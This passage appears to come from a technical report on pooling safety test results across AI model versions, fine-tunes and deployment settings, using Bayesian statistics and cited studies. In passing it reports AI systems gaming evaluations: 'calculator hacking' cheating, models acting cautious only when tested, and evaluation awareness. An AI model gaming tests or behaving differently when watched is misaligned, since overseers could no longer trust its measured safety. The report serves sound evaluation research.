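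For failure rates near 2.8%, a spread of 0.1 in log-odds is 0.27 percentage points, a quarter of the moment estimate for the five releases. If an assessor fixed the spread at that value, the prior would count as much as about 3,700 prompts, and ten failures in the sixth release's 50 prompts would give a pooled rate of only 3.0%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoid depending on a single choice by computing results for a set of priors.

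Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as equivalent when one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule would be dangerous for small safety tests. The sixth release had no failures in 50 prompts, which gives an interval of 0% to 5.7% with a flat prior. The interval for the merged results of the five earlier releases, 2.2% to 3.6%, lies inside that range. The sixth release would therefore count as equivalent to its predecessors even though its failure rate could be twice theirs. A smaller test would widen the interval and make a finding of equivalence more likely.

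A third analysis covers 11,650 results from four models, run at various levels of reasoning effort, on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Models tended to succeed at a task on every attempt or on none. A beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success probability, fitted these results better than a binomial model without that variation. An assessor with repeated runs of an agent safety test should therefore model differences between tasks before pooling results across versions.

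### Partial pooling in a biology trial

Pooling has shaped the findings of one large study of AI risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, a ratio of 0.79. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval for this ratio was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62.

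The researchers then pooled results across the five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. Their model let the effect of AI vary by task, shrank the five effects towards a common value, and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on the core tasks by 1.32 (0.69–2.35). The estimate rose above 1 because pooling drew on other results, and the AI group had done better on four of the five tasks. For a new task of the same general kind, the predicted ratio was 1.42 (0.74–2.62). Hong and colleagues take the upper end as evidence against a very large effect.

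They chose this model from four candidates by cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to. The other three gave similar pooled estimates but different estimates for individual tasks, so the choice of model would matter more to an assessor judging a single release. The prediction for a new task assumes that the task resembles the first five.

The trial also pooled results from different model versions without estimating how they differed. Participants could choose among models from three companies and gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. The estimated effect therefore applies to that mix of models in the summer of 2025, and the trial cannot show how much the effect would change with a different version.

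### Clusters of related prompts

Benchmark authors often write several variations of one prompt, and a model that fails on one will probably fail on the others. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) therefore pools results within clusters of similar prompts. A language model first converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm then groups prompts with similar numbers, and the statistical model gives every prompt in a cluster the same success probability. Because the number of clusters is uncertain, the method averages over different cluster counts, weighting each by how well it explains the results.

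Two small language models, Pythia 2.8B and Mamba 2.8B, answered each prompt 25 times in four sets of attacks from Garak, a tool for finding security weaknesses in such models. Pooling within clusters reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73% on prompts left out of the fit. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

Errors of this size could change the estimated between-version spread in the running example, which assumes independent prompts. Suppose that each release's 400 prompts contained many near-duplicates, so that the count overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3. Each test would then be worth about 308 independent prompts, chance would explain more of the variation in the observed rates, and the estimated spread would fall from 1.07 to 0.97 points. If the factor were more than about 2.7, chance would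 explain all the variation and the estimated spread would be zero, which could leave the assessor with no usable estimate. An assessor who overlooked the duplicates would think that the releases differed more than the data show.

Clustering can also change what the test measures. Llewellyn and colleagues give each cluster equal weight in the overall rate, however many prompts it contains. On attacks that use terminal control codes, the ordinary averages for Mamba and Pythia were 31% and 21%, but the clustered estimates were 26% and 24%. Equal weights are reasonable if the number of variations is an accident of how people wrote the benchmark, but wrong if common requests have more variations because users make them more often. An assessor therefore has to choose weights that match the stated distribution of prompts and use the same weights for every version.

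### Item response theory

Prompts also differ in how much they reveal. Item response theory, which comes from the statistics of human testing, estimates the properties of each question along with the ability of each test-taker. For a safety benchmark, the test-takers are models, the questions are prompts and a safe response usually counts as correct. The most common version gives the probability of a correct response as

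P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(s − b)]),

where s is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates models just above that difficulty from those just below. When s equals b, the probability is 50%. A model one unit above the difficulty gives the correct response 88% of the time if a is 2, but only 62% if a is 0.5.

The information from one response is a²P(1 − P). It is greatest when the model is about equally likely to pass or fail, where a prompt with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as 16 prompts with a discrimination of 0.5. An adaptive test therefore selects the most informative prompt for the current estimate of the model's ability, records the response, updates the estimate and selects again.

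*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. The researchers pooled across models, using all the models' responses to estimate each prompt's difficulty and discrimination. They then estimated each model's ability with a standard normal prior. This resembles empirical Bayes because the ability estimate for a model with few responses shrinks towards the average of the whole collection. That average covers models from dozens of developers, ranging from one billion to about a trillion parameters, so it is a poor starting point for a particular developer's next release.

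Even 192 models were too few to estimate the prompts' properties reliably without further assumptions. The researchers split the models into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating prompts. In the other half, these prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. Adding priors that pulled extreme values inwards raised these figures to 68% and 76%. This is useful evidence for shrinkage in safety data, although it improved the estimates for prompts, not those for new models.

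#### Three kinds of safety score

Safety does not appear to be a single trait, so a model's result on one benchmark may not be a good guide to its results on the rest. One factor explained only 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, while three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They are confident that there are at least two factors, but less sure of the third.

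Abilities on some benchmarks are even negatively correlated. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had correlations of about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious. A model that refuses everything would do well on the first two and badly on the third. Shrinking all three scores towards a common average would hide this trade-off, so an assessor should at least check how results are correlated before pooling them.

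#### Short adaptive tests

To test shorter evaluations, the researchers estimated the prompts' properties from three quarters of the models and predicted full benchmark scores for the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen prompts, or 1–3% of the full benchmark, gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones. But with 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also found that adaptive tests could rank models on safety benchmarks with far fewer prompts.

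These tests are less useful for judging a new release than the savings suggest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held out models at random, not by release date, so a held-out model could have close relatives among the models used for fitting. Their collection includes 36 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. The researchers also note that the same prompts may not stay informative for future models.

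Adaptive tests also avoid prompts that almost every model handles safely, because such prompts do little to help rank models. The researchers removed prompts on which all the models had the same result before fitting anything. This makes sense for ranking, but a safety assessor would want to catch a new release that fails on prompts every earlier model passed, and a ten-prompt adaptive test would probably never include those prompts.

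#### Detecting a changed model

An assessor can also use old results to check whether the new responses still look like the old model's, rather than to estimate the new failure rate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to behave with maximum caution during a test, either throughout or only on some prompts. A check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones, detected 90–97% of the cases where models were cautious on some prompts, but only 35% of those where they were cautious throughout. It also flagged 10% of ordinary models. Comparing a 40-prompt ability estimate with the model's earlier one detected 84% of the cases where models were cautious throughout. The researchers did not test models trained to evade these checks, and such models could be harder to detect.

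The 40-prompt test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The remaining 41 pairs had closely matching abilities on all eight benchmarks, yet their results differed on a median of 1,052 prompts. Some of this was noise, since repeated runs of the same model also gave different results, on 2.8% of prompts in one benchmark and 25% in another. Even so, two versions with similar failure rates may fail on quite different prompts. A pooled rate does not show which prompts a version failed, so an assessor should keep the individual responses from old tests as well as the totals.

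### Successive versions

No published study appears to have pooled safety results across successive versions of a model and checked the pooled estimates against a larger test of the newest one. Luettgau and colleagues suggest, as future work, predicting one model's capabilities from those of another in the same family. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using data on older models to predict how much a new minor version would help people cause harm. Its regression would use the new version's benchmark scores, and human trials would be run as spot checks and when a forecast is worrying. This method has not been tested.

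The closest direct evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the unsafe responses. They compared the resulting forecasts with a much simpler one that relies entirely on the previous release and assumes each kind of misbehaviour will stay equally common.

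For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than the simple forecast for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was not significantly better overall (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate had changed less.

The previous release's rates helped predict the next one's, which gives some support to borrowing. But more than half of the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, and an assessor most needs a warning in those cases. Fresh data were not always reliable either. For "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues did not combine the two forecasts, so their study cannot show whether partial pooling would have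 beaten both.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) correctly uses earlier models to predict later ones, though it covers benchmark scores in general rather than safety failures. It predicts the scores of 27 new models from models released before them and one, five or ten of each new model's own scores. As in the running example, a few scores from the new model helped more than adding more old models.

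Developers already publish some of the data that a direct test would need. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), six of nine AI providers publish safety comparisons between versions. However, some providers let one model name always point to the newest version, so results filed under one name may come from two versions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one service's results changed on 33.6% of the prompts in a benchmark within two months, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

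With properly labelled data, a developer could adapt Fogliato and colleagues' design. The developer would choose a release with a large completed test, draw a random sample of 50 responses, pool them with results from earlier releases only, and compare the estimate with the full test result. Repeating this with many random samples would show how well pooling works for that release, and repeating it for every past release would show how often pooling hides a deterioration. A developer with only six releases would still have very few cases to learn from, and would need other reasons to think that the next release is comparable to the earlier ones.

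## Deciding which versions and settings may be pooled

The pooling formulas can be applied to any set of counts, even if the versions behind them have nothing in common. An assessor must therefore decide which versions to pool before calculating anything, based mainly on how the developer made them. Draper, Hodges and colleagues (1993), in *Exchangeability and Data Analysis*, argue that all statistical work depends on judgements of similarity, which they consider more basic than judgements of probability.

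### What exchangeability requires

Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Bayesian Theory*, explain how much an assessor assumes by treating rates as exchangeable, which means that shuffling their labels would not change the assessor's beliefs. The assessor must hold the same beliefs about each rate, about each pair of rates, and so on for larger groups. Before seeing any results, the assessor must therefore expect the same failure rate from every release. The assessor must also think that any two releases are equally alike, so that a bad result for release 1 would raise the expected failure rate of release 6 as much as an equally bad result for release 5 would.

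Bernardo and Smith illustrate exchangeability with a drawing pin: someone tosses it repeatedly and records whether it lands point up. Most observers would regard the tosses as exchangeable. If the thrower used a metal pin for the odd tosses and a plastic-coated one for the even tosses, many observers would still regard the tosses as exchangeable within each series, but not between the two. This is partial exchangeability, and it probably describes most collections of model versions better than full exchangeability.

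Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who introduced the concept, proved a theorem that connects it to priors. Take a series of pass-or-fail results that could go on without end, and suppose that the assessor regards them as exchangeable. The assessor's probability for any particular series of n results with y failures must then have the form

∫ θ^y × (1 − θ)^(n − y) dQ(θ),

where Q is a probability distribution over rates θ between 0 and 1. An assessor who thinks the order of the results is uninformative must therefore reason as if there were an unknown failure rate with a prior Q. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, applies the same argument one level up. If the rates of several groups are exchangeable, the assessor must reason as if they came from a shared distribution with unknown hyperparameters. This is the justification for fitting one beta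 prior to five releases. The theorem shows only that such a distribution exists and leaves the assessor to find it.

The words "without end" matter because a set of exchangeable results cannot always be extended. Suppose an assessor knows that exactly two of three versions passed an audit, but not which two. The three results are exchangeable, yet Bernardo and Smith show that no fourth result can be added so that all four are exchangeable. Any three of the four would have to include exactly two passes, which is impossible. Likewise, an assessor can regard the first five releases as exchangeable with each other and still have no grounds for adding the sixth.

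The rates can be exchangeable even when the tests differ. *Empirical Bayes for compound adaptive experiments* (2026) makes this distinction for experiments that use different sampling rules. Testing the sixth release on 50 prompts instead of 400 is harmless if the analysis accounts for the extra sampling noise. A new grader with a stricter definition of harm is a problem because it changes the rate that the test measures.

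### When combining problems does harm

Robbins thought the problems being pooled need not be related at all. Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, recall his example of combining observations on a butterfly in Ecuador, an oyster in Maryland and the temperature of a star. They call this "a bit disingenuous", because Robbins had already assumed that the problems were exchangeable and had the same kind of measurement noise.

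Pooling unrelated quantities usually does little harm because, as the blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) notes, they will probably be far apart and shrinkage will hardly move them. But this depends on a good estimate of the spread between them, and five releases are too few to provide one.

Efron and Morris (1973) asked whether to shrink the estimates for two sets of possibly related problems one set at a time or all together, and proposed compromise rules. Efron (2008) returned to the question in *Simultaneous Inference* with an example in which combining the data did harm.

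The data came from brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others, compared at 15,443 locations. A standard analysis of all locations together found 198 significant differences, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When Efron analysed the halves separately, he found 281 in the front and none in the back. The combined analysis had missed differences in the front and reported doubtful ones in the back. Efron then separately analysed a band of 1,956 locations where nearly all the values were high, possibly because of a scanner fault, and found no significant differences there either.

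Pooling data makes an estimate less variable but can bias it. Efron warns that the analyst may get "a good estimate of the wrong quantity". *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) gives an example of two cases with the same test result, 4.49 standard errors from zero. A single prior for all the cases gives both the same estimate, even though one is a real effect and the other is noise.

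Efron advises plotting the results against anything known about the cases. In a study of 12,625 genes, the order in which a machine had read them affected the results. An assessor can likewise plot failure rates against release date, model size or the amount of safety training, although only a very strong pattern will show up in five points.

### How model versions break exchangeability

Developers often build a release from an earlier one, and a fine-tune always starts from an existing model. Closely related models are likely to be more alike than distantly related ones. If the sixth release is a further-trained copy of the fifth, the fifth release's 6 failures are more relevant to it than the first release's 12, but the beta prior fitted earlier gives both results the same influence.

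Assuming exchangeability also means ignoring trends. The fitted prior would be Beta(6.6, 229.6) for any of the 120 possible orders of the five results. If the failures had risen with each release, from 6 to 8, 10, 12 and 20, the prior would still predict a 2.8% failure rate for the sixth release, whereas a straight line through the five log-odds predicts 5.9%. Most people would find the second forecast more believable. As a commenter on *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* points out, an analyst who assumes exchangeability commits in advance to ignoring order, even if the order turns out to be striking.

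Toxicologists face the same problem when they reuse data from control animals in old studies. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (Menssen, Kneuer and colleagues, 2026) models the expected rate in a new control group as δ times the rate in the old groups. Borrowing the old data assumes that δ is 1, but those data alone contain no information about δ.

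#### Training against the test

A developer who finds failures will usually try to fix them. If the training covers prompts from the common test pool, later releases can improve on those prompts without improving as much elsewhere. Let s be the share of test prompts that the training covered. The measured rate is then

s × (rate on covered prompts) + (1 − s) × (rate on new prompts).

The fifth release's 1.5% could come from a rate of 0.2% on covered prompts and 2.8% on new ones, if each made up half the test. In that case, the release would be only slightly safer on new prompts than its four predecessors, whose observed rates averaged 3.1%. Calculating each version's rate only from prompts that its developer kept out of training would fix this problem, but it requires records of what each version was trained on.

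#### Releasing only versions that passed

Published results usually describe models that a developer chose to release. In another invented example, half of all candidate versions have a true failure rate of 2% and half have a rate of 6%. The developer tests each candidate on 400 prompts and releases it if it fails on at most 20. Nearly all the 2% versions pass, but only about 23% of the 6% versions do. The 6% versions therefore make up only 19% of releases, and the average true failure rate is 2.8% among releases, compared with 4% among candidates.

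A prior fitted to past releases would be too optimistic about a candidate, a new version that has not yet passed the test. It would also understate the spread, at 1.6 points instead of 2. Every version with a true rate of 6% that passed did so by luck, with an observed rate of at most 5%.

The best repair is to include the rejected candidates' results. If the developer has not kept them, the assessor can allow for the selection when fitting the prior. Let m(y) be the probability of y failures under given hyperparameters, from the marginal likelihood formula, and let c be the highest count that passes. For a version that passed, the assessor replaces m(y) with

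m(y) / [m(0) + m(1) + … + m(c)].

This works only if the developer applied a fixed rule. Informal decisions, such as retraining a candidate until its results looked acceptable, are much harder to model.

#### Fine-tunes made for different purposes

A company may fine-tune a model to answer billing questions, while someone else fine-tunes the same model to stop it from refusing harmful requests. The two resulting models cannot usefully be treated as draws from one population. Suppose that 19 of 20 tested fine-tunes were safe business tools and one had lost its safeguards. It would be wrong to give the next fine-tune a 5% chance of being unsafe without asking who is making it, because a person who wants an unsafe version can make one. Past fine-tunes may support a claim about future ones with the same purpose and similar training data, but not about every fine-tune that someone might make.

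### Whether ignorance justifies pooling

A defender of pooling could reply that all this misunderstands exchangeability, which expresses an assessor's ignorance and does not require the versions to be the same. The argument goes back at least to 1972, when the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to exchangeable priors for schools because records showed that schools differ widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* answers that he confused "exchangeable" with "identical". In *Am I Allowed a Hierarchy?*, Saunders (2026) asks the related question of whether any state of the world could make a hierarchical model the wrong choice.

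The reply is correct but incomplete. Releases that differ can still be pooled, and the between-version spread measures how much they differ. An assessor who knows that releases differ, but has no idea which are worse, can treat them as exchangeable.

The reply fails once the assessor knows of a difference between one release and the others that is relevant to its failure rate. *Compound decision in the presence of proxies* (2010) gives the example of hormone measurements taken first from men and then from women. Shrinking them all alike ignores sex, so the paper suggests pooling the two groups separately. In the comments on the 2022 blog post, its author adds that when a relevant predictor is available, assuming exchangeability amounts to setting the predictor's coefficient to exactly zero. An assessor who knows that the developer removed refusal training from the sixth release, and pools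 it with the others anyway, is therefore making the strong claim that refusal training has no effect on the failure rate.

Another commenter defends the deliberate use of limited information. Someone who knows only that a clinical trial comes from a particular database can treat it as exchangeable with all the other trials in it. If they learned that it was a phase 2 trial, they would compare it only with other phase 2 trials. This approach is reasonable for a statement about a trial picked at random. But a safety claim concerns a particular release, and its developer knows a great deal about it. Letting developers choose which facts to ignore would also let them choose their comparison group.

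A thought experiment can reveal such knowledge. Suppose someone reliable tells an assessor, who has not yet seen the test results, that exactly one of the six releases has a true failure rate above 10%. If the assessor regards the releases as exchangeable, they must give each a one-in-six chance of being the bad one. If they suspect the sixth more than the others, perhaps because it is the first release that can use a web browser, they do not regard the releases as exchangeable.

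Known differences between releases don't always give the assessor reason to expect different results. If every release used new training data, and nobody could predict whether the change would help or harm, the assessor may expect the same results from each. Some releases may still be more alike than others because of their descent, which requires a different correction.

### Regression on known differences

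When an assessor can measure the differences that matter, the simplest repair is to predict each version's rate from them and pool only what the prediction leaves unexplained. Let x stand for a version's known features, such as its size or release date, and let f(x) be the rate that a regression predicts from them. The assumption is now conditional exchangeability: among versions with the same x, shuffling the labels would not change the assessor's beliefs. The formula that Fogliato and colleagues used for benchmark topics becomes

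pooled rate = [A × z + σ² × f(x)] / (A + σ²),

where z is the version's observed rate, σ² its sampling variance and A the variance of the true rates around the regression. If the features explain the differences well, A is small and the old data count for more.

Regression is less useful with only five releases. In the running example, a line fitted to the log-odds of failure in release order has a slope of −0.12 per release, with a standard error of 0.16. It predicts a 1.8% failure rate for the sixth release, but the 95% range for the result of another 400-prompt test runs from 0.2% to 15%. With two or three more features, the regression could fit all five points almost exactly and would still predict badly.

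No regression can estimate the effect of a feature that only the new version has. If the first five releases had no web browser, their results contain no information about what adding one does. The assessor can then use a prior opinion about the effect or, as is usually better, test the new release.

### Groups within groups

When versions fall into families, such as several fine-tunes of each release, a model with two levels allows relatives to be more alike than strangers. It writes the true rate of a fine-tune as

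θ = μ + b + c,

where μ is the overall mean, b is the same for all fine-tunes of one release, and c differs between them. If b has standard deviation τ_b and c has standard deviation τ_c, two fine-tunes of one release have a correlation of τ_b² / (τ_b² + τ_c²), while fine-tunes of different releases have none.

Suppose τ_b is 1.07 points, the estimate for the five releases, and τ_c is 0.5 points, an invented figure. The correlation within a family is then 0.82. If an assessor knows a family's average well, the prediction for a new fine-tune in that family has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. For a fine-tune of a new release, the standard deviation is at least 1.18 points, because both kinds of variation apply.

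Bernardo gives a formula for estimating a family's average from n well-tested fine-tunes. The weight on their observed average is n × τ_b² / (n × τ_b² + τ_c²), and the remaining weight goes on the overall mean. The weight on the observed average is 82% with one fine-tune and 95% with four.

The two levels also keep an assessor from treating many fine-tunes of one release as broad evidence. Suppose an assessor has precise results for 20 fine-tunes, all from the same release, and uses their average to estimate μ. The error has a standard deviation of 1.08 points, almost as large as for a single fine-tune. If the 20 came from 20 different releases, the standard deviation would be 0.26 points. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (2010) warns that assuming an endless supply of relevant past cases can produce "a certain reckless optimism". A table of 20 fine-tunes with similar results can lead to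 that mistake because it looks like a large sample of versions.

### A random walk along the line of releases

If each release grows out of the one before, it may be better to assume that the changes are exchangeable instead of the rates. A random walk does this. It starts from the latest release and adds a random step. Using log-odds keeps the rates between 0 and 1:

log-odds of release t + 1 = log-odds of release t + step, with steps drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ω².

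The observed rates in the running example, in release order, are 3.0%, 2.0%, 5.0%, 2.5% and 1.5%. Their log-odds are −3.48, −3.89, −2.94, −3.66 and −4.18, so the four jumps are −0.42, +0.95, −0.72 and −0.52. The average squared jump is 0.465, but part of this is sampling noise. The noise variance of one result in log-odds is about 1/failures + 1/safe answers, and the variances for two neighbouring releases sum to 0.205 on average. Subtracting this from 0.465 leaves ω² = 0.260, so a typical step is 0.51, which multiplies or divides a small failure rate by about 1.7.

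The forecast for the sixth release starts from the fifth release's 1.5%, which has a noise variance of 0.169. The 95% range in log-odds is

−4.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.260 + 0.169) = −4.18 ± 1.28,

or about 0.4% to 5.2%. A fuller calculation would also use the earlier releases to correct the starting point, since 6 failures measure it poorly. That moves the start to 1.9% and the range to 0.6–5.9%.

The beta prior fitted earlier gives a range of 1.1% to 5.2%, so the upper ends happen to agree, but the estimates after testing differ. Starting from 1.5%, the walk gives the sixth release a rate of 1.3% after no failures in 50 prompts, compared with 2.3% under the beta prior. After ten failures it gives about 11%, compared with 5.8%. The walk thus gives a lower rate to a release that tests well and responds more to one that tests badly. Its forecasts also become less certain for later releases. If the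 sixth release were not tested, the range for the seventh would be 0.3% to 7.2%.

Four jumps give only a very rough estimate of ω. If we treat them as independent normal draws, which is only roughly true, an 80% interval for ω runs from about 0.2 to 1.2. The forecast for the sixth release is 0.6% to 3.6% at the low end of that interval and 0.1% to 17% at the high end. A 95% interval for ω would include zero, so the true rate might not have changed at all.

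Five releases are too few to show whether a walk is the right model. One check is the sum of the squared jumps between consecutive releases divided by the sum of the squared deviations from the mean. This ratio averages 2 for results in random order and should be about 1.3 for the fitted walk, including test noise. Here it is 2.1, which slightly favours exchangeable rates, but it can easily vary by 0.7 through chance. An assessor therefore has to choose between the models mainly by looking at how the developer trained the releases. The walk is more plausible if each release continued the training of the last, while exchangeable rates may be closer to the truth if each was trained from scratch. If the records don't show which was done, the assessor should report the results from both models.

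### Reweighting for a new deployment setting

As the earlier example of prompts in two languages showed, a different mix of requests can change the failure rate of the same model. If the assessor has sorted the old test prompts by type, the new rate follows from a formula that Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, use for safety-critical systems:

failure rate in the new setting = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₖqₖ,

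where tᵢ is the share of requests of type i in the new setting and qᵢ is the failure rate on that type.

Suppose a version fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 10% of risky ones:

| Ordinary / risky requests | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 5.05% |
| 98 / 2 | 0.30% |
| 20 / 80 | 8.02% |

The highest of these rates is about 27 times the lowest. An assessor should therefore convert every version's results to the same mix before estimating the between-version spread. Otherwise, differences between the tests will look like differences between the versions.

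Pan (2026), in *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, simulated the same repair for a medical trial that borrowed data from earlier control patients. The earlier group had a different mix of two patient types from the new trial. Borrowing within each type and then weighting the results to match the trial population reduced the bias from 1.94 to 0.80 percentage points with the largest set of earlier data.

Reweighting needs enough old data on every prompt type that matters in the new setting. A 400-prompt test with a 98/2 mix contains only 8 risky prompts. Using it to predict the failure rate for the 20/80 mix gives a standard error of about 8.5 points, which is larger than the rate itself. There is also a 43% chance that none of the 8 prompts produces a failure, which would make the new setting appear almost perfectly safe. A test with 200 prompts of each type would reduce the standard error to 1.7 points.

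The formula also assumes that each type's failure rate stays the same in the new setting. Salako and colleagues also require the mix of requests within each type to stay the same, and they warn that errors in generating test cases can break this assumption. "Chemistry questions" from school pupils and from people seeking weapons may have the same label but very different failure rates. Narrower types reduce this problem but leave fewer old prompts in each type.

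With a language model, the assumption can fail even when the requests are identical. New system instructions, a long conversation history, access to tools or evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested) may change how the model responds. If the rate on risky requests rises from 10% to 20% in the new setting, the true rate for the 20/80 mix is 16.02%, while the formula still gives 8.02%. More data from the old setting cannot correct this error, so the assessor has to test some prompts of each type in the new setting, with its actual instructions, tools and safeguards.

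### Questions to answer before pooling

Similar results can have different meanings, so results alone can be a poor guide to which data to pool. *Combining data from experiments that may be similar* develops a method that uses the observed data to determine how much to pool and which experiments to include. But Pan compared two sets of old data that could not be told apart by their outcomes alone. Both had the same distribution of outcomes, but one was sound and the other was affected by recording errors that nobody could correct. When Pan pooled the faulty set completely, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 60.8% of the time.

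Pan therefore recommends classifying old data as usable, repairable or unusable before checking whether they agree with the new results. Methods that give old data less weight after a conflict come later and apply only to what remains. For a new version or setting, these questions cover the main decisions:

1. Which version, setting and kind of failure does the claim concern? Without an answer, there is no way to judge whether old data are relevant.
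2. Did the old tests measure the same kind of failure, on prompts kept out of training? If the grading rules changed but the developer saved the responses, regrade them. If nobody can recover the missing information, leave the data out.
3. Do the results include candidates that the developer rejected? If they do not, correct for the selection or limit the claim to versions that pass the same test.
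4. If one version had a very high failure rate, would some versions be more suspect than others before anyone saw the results? If so, identify the known difference responsible and do not pool as if it were absent.
5. Did earlier versions vary in that respect? If they did, use regression, families or a random walk. If the difference is new, test the new version before relying on the old ones.
6. For a new setting, are there enough old prompts of each important type, and have fresh tests shown similar failure rates on each type there? If not, reweighting cannot support the claim.

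## Measured changes in safety between versions, fine-tunes and settings

The between-version spread of 1.07 percentage points in the running example is estimated from only five releases, so an assessor would want to know whether real versions differ by about that much. The best-controlled measurements come from fine-tunes, because researchers can test the same model before and after training. Measurements of successive releases are closer to what a developer needs but harder to interpret, because the users, the tools and the models' awareness of being tested often change at the same time.

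### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat became more likely to answer harmful requests after training on general-purpose questions and answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how repeatable such results are.

Researchers at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public sets of 14,624 questions and answers. They ran each fine-tuning five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the computer's random choices. They saved a version of the model after each of five passes through the data and tested every version on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

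In every case, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled, but by varying amounts. Five Llama versions fine-tuned with the same data, settings and number of passes, but different seeds, fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. The standard error of a 440-prompt test at these rates is about 2 points, so five identical models would typically span 4 or 5 points. The seed therefore probably had a real effect, although the evidence is weaker because this was the widest of many gaps. Repeated tests of the same version also gave different scores, which varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

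The content of the training data seems to have mattered more than training itself. Llama was much less harmful after Fraser and colleagues trained it on its own answers than after they trained it on human-written answers to the same questions. Two fine-tunes can therefore differ in safety even when they use the same questions and training procedure.

Failure counts also don't measure how serious the failures are. On requests for hate speech, fine-tuning made Mistral's harmful answers more toxic on average, and a few were extremely toxic. Llama's answers became only slightly more toxic, even though it fulfilled more requests. An assessor who pools counts from two versions assumes that failures in both are similarly serious.

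Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, measured more combinations of models and tasks. They fine-tuned five models on 9,000 examples of each of four harmless tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. They then measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, on three benchmarks. The average rose from 32.2% to 39.9%, but the change depended heavily on the model:

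| Base model | Attack success before | Average after fine-tuning | Changes across the four tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | +4.5 to +17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | +5.0 to +19.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | +6.5 to +24.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | −2.9 to +4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | −2.6 to +8.1 |

Seventeen of the 20 fine-tunes became less safe. A prior centred on the parent model's failure rate would therefore be too optimistic for them, however wide it was. Fine-tunes of the same base model tended to change by similar amounts, with a correlation of about 0.4. This supports the two-level model described earlier, though the correlation is only a rough estimate because it comes from five base models.

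The effect also depended on the training task. Training the models to classify text as positive or negative raised attack success by 12.6 points on average, compared with 4.5 for training them to answer yes-or-no questions. Neither task is obviously related to harmful requests, so an assessor would have had trouble predicting which was riskier.

### Public fine-tunes of two base models

Models that people share online vary more in purpose and quality than those made for an experiment. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested public fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B on five sets of harmful requests. They scored each model from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behaviour, and compared it with the instruction-trained model it came from. The 11 fine-tunes changed as follows:

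| Change in safety score | Number of fine-tunes | Points lost or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 10 points | 2 | −14.2, −13.5 |
| Fell by 5 to 10 points | 1 | −5.7 |
| Fell by less than 5 points | 5 | −3.1, −2.7, −2.0, −1.9, −1.1 |
| Rose by less than 10 points | 2 | +0.5, +6.2 |
| Rose by more than 10 points | 1 | +18.5 |

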